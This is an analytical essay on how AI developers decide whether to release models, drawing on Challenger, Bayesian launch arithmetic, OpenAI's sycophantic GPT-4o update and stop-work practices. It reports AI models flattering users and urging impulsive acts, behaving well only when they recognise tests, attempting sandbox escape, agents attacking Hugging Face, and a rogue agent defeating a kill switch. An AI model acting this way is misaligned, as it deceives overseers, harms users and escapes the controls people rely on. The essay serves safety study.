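On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signatories argue that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI systems, even though it warns that they could "concentrate power and escape human control". They also accuse it of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it weakens its pledges and lobbies for rules that suit it. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories include safety researchers who want AI development to slow down and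 accelerationists who want it to go as fast as possible. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion.

The critics' best evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the filing for the company's share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude can help build the next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, far above any risk that a regulator of factories or reactors would tolerate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cited that figure alongside Amodei's statement in September that self-improving AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

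But Amodei's 25 per cent estimate covers AI as a whole, not just Anthropic's releases, and the company's defence depends on that difference. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson, responding to a researcher's resignation some time before the statement, said the company had always been open about both "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks".

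Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent with Anthropic in the race and would be 27 per cent without it. Then Anthropic makes the world safer by building, and the size of the total risk is not an objection. If the chance would have been 20 per cent without Anthropic, because one fewer competitor means less pressure on the rest, the company adds five percentage points of risk. Nobody can measure what the risk would be without Anthropic, and people who have joined a company, hold its shares and like their colleagues have strong motives to believe that it lowers the risk. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made this point when he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

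This reasoning also sets no upper limit on risk. A company that compares itself only with its worst rival can accept more risk whenever that rival does, and every competitor can reason the same way. A British factory can't justify exceeding the ceiling by pointing out that a neighbouring factory is worse. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the British regulator can close the neighbouring factory, whereas Anthropic can't close anyone else's laboratory.

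Anthropic says it cannot stop alone because nobody can stop the other developers, so its lobbying is a fair test of its sincerity. According to Wiblin, the company privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a model's training only by proving to a single court that the risk was imminent, and the court's order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had cause to distrust an administration in which some officials were hostile to it. Still, Anthropic's own argument gives it an unusually strong reason to want the government to have an effective way to halt training. Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, describing the problem as one of communication.

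Others object to which harms the debate covers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that existing chatbots can do. Staff could agree completely on a limit for the risk of engineered pandemics and still have no shared view of how much risk of fraud is acceptable.

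In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), an outsider, called the company's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate. The public argument tends to miss that when a leader states a high risk and keeps building, the staff may be alert to danger or may have grown used to hearing high risk estimates before a launch.

### How damaged seals became acceptable

Organisations can also change their limit without announcing it. The standard example is the Challenger launch. Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of segments. At every joint, two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, were there to stop hot gas from escaping, with the second as a backup. The original design was meant to keep hot gas from ever reaching the rings.

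Engineers found the first damage after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Gas had eaten into one of the rings, and after investigating, they attributed the erosion to small holes in the putty that shielded the joint. They then calculated how deep the erosion could go before a ring failed, and accepted the damage because it was well short of that depth. As more flights came back with eroded rings, they came to expect erosion and worried only when it was worse than what they had seen before.

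Feynman thought NASA's reasoning was absurd. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed when cut one full radius deep, so NASA claimed a "safety factor of three". But engineers use that term for a part that can bear three times its expected load without damage, and the rings were not expected to erode at all. A bridge that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary lorry has no safety factor, even if it doesn't collapse.

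The warnings grew stronger in 1985. After a cold launch that January, engineers found soot between the two rings of a joint, which meant gas had got past the first. After an April flight, they found that the first ring in one joint had burned through and its backup had eroded. NASA formally made resolving the problem a condition of further launches, then waived that condition for one flight after another. In July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure could cause a catastrophe and loss of life.

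On the evening of 27 January 1986, with below-freezing temperatures forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA. They recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the January 1985 launch. NASA's managers challenged the evidence for a link with cold, because the engineers had also seen damage at 75°F. One manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's people left the line to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

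The Challenger engineers had the evidence they needed in their records, but their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, so the damage looked unrelated to temperature. When the Rogers Commission later added the undamaged flights, the pattern was clear. All four launches with joints colder than 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches.

After years of studying the documents, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had followed the rules. They had not, as many people believed, knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Each time engineers reported the sign of danger, the organisation formally acknowledged and reviewed it, and managers and engineers together signed a decision to accept the risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people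 gradually come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers had to argue with weak data against a position they had helped to write, in an organisation that respected numbers.

Boisjoly's memo and the engineers' objections that night suggest that not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, but Vaughan's explanation does not require that everyone did. NASA's forms recorded whether a risk was "acceptable", not how large it was, so someone who privately put the risk at 1 in 100 could sign the same page as someone who put it at 1 in 100,000. Once both had signed, the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to stop the next flight, and they needed new evidence to meet it.

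### Whether AI developers are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI through four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance, because people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Through "structural secrecy", the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, operators handled small faults informally and so left little for anyone else to analyse. Finally, independent oversight weakens as inspectors come to rely on those they inspect, as when Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX.

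False assurance is the easiest of the four to check with arithmetic. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, the chance of that record was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. If management's figure was right, it was almost 100 per cent. The 24 successes therefore favoured management's estimate by only about five to four, though they must have felt like much stronger evidence. A few dozen AI releases without a catastrophe are equally weak evidence that the risk per release is tiny.

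Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are at work in AI. Companies mostly write, run and enforce their own safety policies, and several safety researchers have left OpenAI and other laboratories, complaining that products came first. These facts are well documented, but there is much less support for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Of the four works cited for it, one is a book from 2014 and two are papers from 2016 and 2018. Those writers could explain why a race might lower standards, but they wrote too early to observe how companies make launch decisions in 2026.

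Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the comparison with NASA. An inspector can measure how deeply a rubber ring has eroded, but people testing an AI system often cannot tell a worrying anomaly from ordinary behaviour. AI developers also know far more about this kind of failure than NASA did. That knowledge may help, although people can give talks about Challenger and still approve their own next launch for the same reasons NASA did.

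A more basic problem is that all three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Suppose that a hundred organisations work under pressure, trust their record and rely on friendly inspectors, and that three have a catastrophe. Researchers who study only those three will find the mechanisms in each, and readers may infer that the other 97 are headed for catastrophe too. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered. But those studies applied the concept of drift, and researchers who set out to apply a concept usually find a case that fits. A better comparison would include organisations that faced the same pressures and corrected themselves, although these are rarely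 the subject of a major public investigation.

To tell learning from drift without waiting for an accident, Barkett and colleagues suggest tracking how a company revises its safety policies over time. The revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and moves by competitors if its standards are drifting.

Anthropic's revisions show how hard the test is to apply. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. Vaughan described the same sequence of a breach, a finding of little risk and a looser standard. But a sensible manager would also extend a deadline that was making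 the tests worse, and Anthropic itself disclosed the breach.

Anthropic later both tightened and loosened its policy. In March 2025 it added thresholds. In May, the month it first put its security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It gave two reasons for the largest change, in February 2026. It said it had learned that its thresholds were ambiguous, and it argued that pausing alone while competitors moved ahead could make the world less safe. The test is supposed to separate these two kinds of reason.

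## Agreeing on what to do when the evidence is unclear

Staff who agree on how much risk is acceptable still have to decide what to do when they can't tell whether a model exceeds that level. The model that gave real help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in two out of fifty trials could plausibly have a true rate of helping anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. If it helped in twenty of the next five hundred trials, the range would shrink to roughly 2.5 to 6 per cent, but someone has to decide whether to delay the launch to run them.

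A group can settle unclear cases in advance by agreeing on a rule. It could launch only when somebody has shown that the system is safe, or launch unless somebody has shown that it is unsafe. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong and to opposite decisions when it is weak, because they put the burden of proof on different people. American law uses both. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the agency generally has to show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before it can force the maker to stop selling it.

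No test can prove that a large AI model has no serious flaw, so people who want proof of safety must say how much evidence would satisfy them. Some industries ask for a safety case, which is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People who want proof of danger must say what evidence they would accept short of an accident. NASA's managers did not make that clear on the eve of the Challenger launch, when they disputed the engineers' evidence about the effects of cold.

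Colleagues can also follow different rules without noticing. A tester who thinks the company launches a model only if it looks safe may report that something feels wrong and assume she has stopped the launch. An executive who thinks the company launches unless there is proof of a problem may find no proof in her report and approve the launch.

### An alarm that is probably false

In a hypothetical company, 5 per cent of the models proposed for release have a serious flaw. Experienced staff spend an afternoon with each model and object if something seems wrong. They object to 40 per cent of the flawed models and 20 per cent of the sound ones.

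Out of 1,000 proposed releases, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. The testers object to 20 of the flawed ones and 190 of the sound ones, so an objection is right 20 times in 210. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(flaw | objection) = (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 9.5 per cent

Whether the company should act on a 9.5 per cent chance of a flaw depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a flawed launch does 50 times as much harm as a delay, and the company would use the delay to find and repair any flaw. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, launching does as much harm on average as 50*p* delays, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. After an objection, launching does as much harm on average as almost five delays, so the launch should wait even though the alarm is probably false.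 Under a rule of "launch unless shown unsafe", the company launches anyway, because anyone in the meeting can truthfully point out that the testers' objections are wrong about nine times out of ten.

When the testers raise no objection, the chance of a flaw falls only to 3.8 per cent (30 in 790), which is still above 2 per cent. At these costs, the launch should wait whatever the testers say, and the company needs a better test. The decision would depend on the rough check only if a flawed launch cost between about 10 and 26 times as much as a delay.

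A delay is also worthwhile only if somebody uses it to learn something. If the company runs a careful test that catches 90 per cent of flaws and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 9.5 to about 1.2 per cent, and the launch can go ahead. In practice, companies seldom know any of these rates, partly because when a company holds a model back and changes it, nobody finds out what the original would have done.

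### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to decide how to handle an objection of this kind in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the episode in a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

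The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and the developer scores them with several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

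Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include the work of its researchers on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

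OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and a week later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was using the automated tests and A/B results to overrule the human checks.

The good results deserved less weight than OpenAI gave them. A flattering model is likely to please people in a short trial at least as much as a good one, so the trial could hardly distinguish them. If a flawed model would pass a test as easily as a sound one, passing should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' approval and then measured users' approval to judge whether the training had worked. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence from people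 looking for something other than users' approval.

Staff monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules on qualitative warnings. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception were used more to track progress. The company said it would now treat deception, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like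 A/B testing look good". It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates, which it hadn't done this time because it expected few people to notice.

On paper, this shifted some of the burden of proof to those who want to launch. OpenAI did not say how strongly testers must object, or who judges this. It also did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. If testers had called each one slightly off, the April warning was weaker evidence of a problem than it looks in hindsight.

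### Strong responses to weak signals

The testers' unease was a weak signal, an early and ambiguous sign of a problem that is probably harmless but might not be. Such signals are a central concern of research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began this research in the 1980s. *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes five habits of these organisations. People in them treat small failures as possible symptoms of large ones, distrust simple explanations, watch day-to-day operations closely, practise recovering from mistakes, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

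Weick and Sutcliffe argue that people naturally respond weakly to weak signs of trouble, and that high-reliability organisations have learned to respond strongly. On the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The officers diverted every aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day they held a ceremony on deck to commend the seaman for reporting his own mistake.

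A company can respond strongly without cancelling a launch. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers to spend two more days talking to the model as a lonely teenager or a man about to leave his job might, until they could say what bothered them. With little effort, this might have identified a specific problem behind their unease.

The ceremony on the carrier mattered as well. In the example above, 190 of every 210 objections concern sound models, so most of the resulting delays will look needless afterwards. If managers treat each of those delays as a mistake, testers will learn to object less, and the company will abandon a sensible rule because of delays that were expected under it.

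The research has limits as a guide for AI developers. Silbey complained that researchers explained away failures at the organisations they held up as models, and those organisations also had unusual advantages. A navy doesn't lose customers when it stops flying for an afternoon, and everyone on a flight deck knows what a loose tool can do to an engine. Staff at an AI company often have to decide whether an odd result is a sign of danger at all.

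### Precautionary classification

When companies cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, they sometimes treat it as dangerous and release it with the safeguards a dangerous model would need. This approach, called precautionary classification, lets them avoid the choice between launching and waiting, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave the safeguards off.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards, although it had not established that the model passed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The safeguards included automated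 filters that watched conversations for weapons-related requests and blocked dangerous answers. Anthropic also added protections against theft of the model, including a limit on how fast data could leave its servers.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer, as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and to the higher "Critical" level with GPT-6 Astra in August.

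The costs in the worked example help explain why this is attractive. Suppose the safeguards cost a tenth as much as a delay and prevent nine-tenths of the harm. At a 9.5 per cent chance of a flaw, launching with them costs on average a little under 0.6 times as much as a delay, and far less than launching without them. Above a chance of about 18 per cent, waiting costs less. The result depends heavily on how much harm the safeguards prevent, and a company can be as unsure about its filters as about its model.

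Precaution is also easier for a company if the label commits it to less. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the label committed OpenAI to in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that has stopped trying to find out whether a model is dangerous may also learn little that would help it with the next threshold, where filters may not be enough.

### When models recognise the test

Both rules depend on tests, and models increasingly behave as though they can detect when they are being tested. A capable model has been trained on a lot of text about how researchers evaluate AI systems, so it may infer that a situation is artificial if the prompt describes an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic found evidence in 2025 that such inferences affect behaviour. When its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, the model misbehaved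 somewhat more often in some cases.

By late 2026, this had become a reason for people inside the companies to doubt their own results. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports a warning from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned that autumn. He said the latest models may recognise that a test concerns their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, and may then behave well for the test but quite differently in real use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises a paper on related gaps in safety testing that Anthropic published on 13 November. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, or the model may find a shortcut to a passing score. It may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after several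 innocent-looking follow-ups. Companies also use AI systems to grade the answers, and these may pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning.

A clean result can be much less informative if a flawed model can recognise the test. The careful test from the earlier example catches 90 per cent of flaws and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models. If the chance of a flaw starts at 5 per cent, a clean result should lower it to about 0.6 per cent. But if a flawed model has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, the test catches only 27 per cent of flaws, and a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 4.1 per cent. The report looks the same in both cases, but if the launch threshold is a 2 per cent chance of a flaw, the first model should launch and the second should wait.

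A bad result is also harder to interpret when the model may have known it was being tested. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in 1.5 per cent of test runs. The rate outside tests could be higher if the model sometimes recognised the test and behaved better because of it, or lower if it treated an obvious test as a puzzle in which escaping does no harm.

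Testers have partial remedies. Anthropic recommends new questions and long simulated conversations in which another AI system plays the user and responds to what the model says. In work published in October 2026, OpenAI tested its monitoring systems on recordings of real incidents as well as simulated ones. Realistic tests are harder to recognise, but each generation of models may also be better at recognising them. A group that launches a model only after it passes its tests could follow that rule exactly and still get less protection from it over time.

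### Release, observe, repair

If tests are unreliable, a company can try to learn from actual use. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It releases a system, sees what goes wrong, fixes it and uses what it has learned to make the next system safer. This is a coherent response to unclear evidence, though it can look like impatience. People who accept this approach will treat an ambiguous test result as a reason to release carefully and watch what happens.

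OpenAI set out the reasoning in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, as a sudden leap from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. If so, developers could only practise for the leap, and it would make sense to treat weak systems with great caution. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of the year for fear of misuse. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and considers its earlier caution with weak systems "disproportionate to their apparent power". In a continuous series, developers can learn something about each system from the one before it.

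The GPT-4o episode gives this view some support, although OpenAI handled the warning badly. Within a weekend, ordinary use revealed a fault that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and could hardly have discovered in a laboratory. Frequent small releases also give the public time to adapt, whereas a company that worked in secret for five years might release something nobody was ready for. And if models behave differently when they recognise a test, ordinary use may be the only way to see how they really behave.

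The argument for iterative deployment is that a bad update does less harm if the company can withdraw it quickly. In the worked example, if quick withdrawal makes a flawed launch only 5 times as bad as a delay, rather than 50 times, the threshold for waiting rises from 2 to 20 per cent. The testers' objection has a 9.5 per cent chance of being right, so it should then not stop the launch.

Mowshowitz is uneasy about the lesson OpenAI drew from GPT-2. He thinks everyone is in serious trouble if people decide that the company merely "looked silly" and never work out what was wrong with its choice. A justified precaution also usually ends with nothing bad happening.

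### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Robinson published his criticism in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wanted to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, and traced OpenAI's approach to safety to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*.

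In the NPR interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (WBOI, 2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots" but does not suit agents, which take actions in the world. He wrote that repairing problems after they appear "guarantees periodic failures" and that some future failures may be impossible to repair. He cited the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. He also cited a more recent incident, recounted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

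Robinson wants AI developers to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. A tired mechanic may tick the wrong box, but other checks stop the unsafe aircraft from taking off. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before companies build much more capable systems.

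OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. According to Mint, OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and extending real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The company did stop some work in 2026, which supports its reply. But Robinson's complaint is that the company acts after the failure, and pausing after an incident is consistent with that.

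His testimony is strongest on how OpenAI prepared its launches. As Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out, he is neither a data scientist nor a programmer. His job was to understand what the technical teams were doing and explain it to outsiders. That let him see whether the teams had time to work carefully, but it gave him less basis for judging how likely a future model is to escape human control. He is also only one former employee, and those who stayed may describe the same launches differently.

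The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is complicated because both industries learned much of what they know from disasters. Engineers studied each crash and changed the next aircraft, which is a form of iterative deployment. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown, and that nobody would be able to apply what they learned from it.

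Redundancy also works best against accidents. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Unlike a faulty valve, a model trying to get out might look for the other safeguards, and whatever let it defeat the first could help it defeat the rest. Robinson asked on NPR what happens if a model is better at getting out of a sandbox than people are at keeping it in, and concluded that developers would then have to rely on its wanting to do the right thing.

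### Recoverable and irreversible harm

In a 1987 article on culture and reliability, Weick observed that organisations cannot learn mainly by trial and error if they cannot contain their errors. They have to rely on substitutes such as simulations, imagination and stories about other people's accidents.

Iterative deployment is therefore a good rule when people will notice a failure soon, the company can withdraw the system, and withdrawing it stops most of the damage. A clumsy change to ChatGPT's tone meets those conditions. The sycophantic update only partly met them, because OpenAI could restore the old model in a day but could not undo what someone had done on the updated model's advice that Saturday. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it. With agents, the harm may even come before the release, as it did at Hugging Face, so a company that waits until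 deployment to start observing starts too late.

When harm is irreversible and large, the burden of proof belongs on those who want to proceed, but the worked example suggests that this burden can be very heavy. If a disaster is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, waiting is the better choice whenever the risk of disaster exceeds 0.01 per cent, and a test that misses one flaw in ten cannot bring a 5 per cent risk close to that. A company that applied this threshold would have to wait until it had some other ground for confidence, such as a proven way to contain the system or an understanding of why it behaves as it does.

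Much depends on whether people think a failure could be reversed, and that may be unclear too. A product manager may see a model's odd behaviour in a sandbox as a bug to fix next week, while a safety engineer sees the first sign of a problem nobody will be able to fix. Before a launch, they could ask each other to describe how the company would discover the failure and reverse it. If neither can, they have no basis for treating the harm as recoverable.

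## Who can stop a release, and whether they do

An engineer who expects an irreversible failure has to stop the launch before the failure happens. She has formal authority if her company's rules allow her to do this. She has effective authority only if she would use that right when she was worried and the stop would hold until somebody had looked into her concern.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its full formal authority over the company's chief executive to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Although the dispute was not about a particular release, any director who later considered overruling him on one would have remembered how it ended. By contrast, any member of the imaginary team that makes drug-dose software can stop a release, although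 no document gives them that authority.

### Three ways to stop work

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who finds a fault or falls behind pulls a cord that runs beside the line (some plants now use buttons). A chime sounds, and a light on an overhead board shows which station needs help. The line keeps moving while a team leader comes over. They have until the car reaches the end of that station, usually less than a minute, to solve the problem. If they do, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops; otherwise it stops there until they can restart it safely.

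When a worker on a Toyota assembly line pulls the cord, it calls for help, and the line stops only if the help is not enough, so a mistaken pull causes little disruption. A 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. John Shook, who worked for Toyota when it opened a joint plant with General Motors in 1984, recalled that GM's managers were surprised to hear that workers would have the right to stop the line. Toyota's managers answered that workers would have an obligation to stop it. This obligation means that workers who pull the cord don't have to explain why they are being difficult.

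Oil rigs, chemical works and building sites use stop-work authority, a recognised right to halt an activity on safety grounds without first getting permission. Typically, the worker stops the task, makes the area safe and tells a supervisor. They then examine and correct the hazard, and record what happened so other crews can learn from it. Since 2013, American regulations have required offshore operators to let everyone on a facility use this authority, without fear of reprisal, when there is imminent danger. One person with "ultimate work authority" decides when work can resume and must record the decision in writing.

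Those regulations came after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, in which a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. Workers on that rig already had the right to stop the job. On the evening of the blowout, the crew ran a pressure test to check that the well was sealed and got readings that should have alarmed them. The right to stop work did not help because they accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and convinced themselves that the work was not dangerous.

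With Google's error budget, product managers and reliability engineers agree on a downtime limit before anyone has a launch to defend. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, which an automated system tracks. If a bad release takes the service down for 25 minutes, releases continue. If a 20-minute outage follows, the total exceeds the limit, and the team releases only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. In a sample policy that Google's engineers published in 2018, disputes about the calculation or the freeze go to the chief technology officer. The freeze doesn't depend on an engineer being willing to object, and product teams have their own reason to test carefully because outages can delay their next launch.

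The method works for outages because they are common, easy to recognise and soon over. Catastrophes are so rare that the automated system would have almost nothing to count. If a company tolerated one disaster in 1,000 releases and the true risk were ten times higher, it would still have a two-in-three chance of getting through forty releases with its budget untouched. It would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that it was meeting its target. Freezing later releases would not undo a disaster that had already happened.

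An AI developer could instead set a budget for warning signs, such as a model's attempts to leave its sandbox, and freeze training when monitors caught more than an agreed number in a month. It would then have to decide how many small escapes indicate an unacceptable risk of a large one. Staff would have a reason to define "attempt" narrowly, and any attempts the model hid from the monitors would not count towards the budget.

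### The landings pilots should abandon

Airline pilots have unusually clear authority to stop a landing without anyone's permission. An approach is unstable if the aircraft reaches a set height above the runway and is, for example, still too fast, too high or not set up for landing. Airline policies then call for a go-around, in which the crew abandon the landing, climb away and try again.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies aviation safety, found that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue about 97 per cent of those to a landing. In every 1,000 approaches, crews therefore go around on only about one of the roughly 35 where the policy calls for it.

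More than 2,300 pilots answered a survey for the Foundation's project, which compared those who had continued an unstable approach with those who had gone around. The pilots who continued had perceived less risk and had discussed it less with the other pilot. Many thought their company's limits were unrealistically strict. Managers did little to enforce the policy, so a pilot who ignored it could reasonably conclude that they did not object.

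These answers have a weakness, because a pilot who landed safely has reason to remember the approach as safe. But the pilots' view had some basis, since nearly all unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, and a go-around uses fuel, delays passengers and has dangers of its own. The Foundation found that about one in ten reported go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome. It also estimated that going around could have prevented 54 per cent of all accidents over 16 years. Crews experience the inconvenience each time they go around, but they almost never know when doing so has prevented an accident.

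Fear of punishment explains only part of this behaviour. Many airlines promise not to blame pilots for going around, but that promise doesn't help when pilots see no danger. People also take a policy less seriously when its limits seem too strict. Staff at an AI company may react similarly if every new model sets off the same alarm and no harm ever follows.

### What a mistaken stop costs the person who makes it

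Fear matters more for an employee who does suspect a problem but isn't sure. Say that stopping a real flaw is worth 1 to an engineer, in credit and a clear conscience. A false alarm costs her 10 if nobody backs her and nothing if her managers do. Keeping quiet is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the flaw is real and *b* is the chance that her managers will back her, stopping the launch pays off for her on average when

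*p* > 10 × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)

| Chance of backing | How sure she must be before she stops the launch |
|---|---|
| None | 91 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9 per cent |

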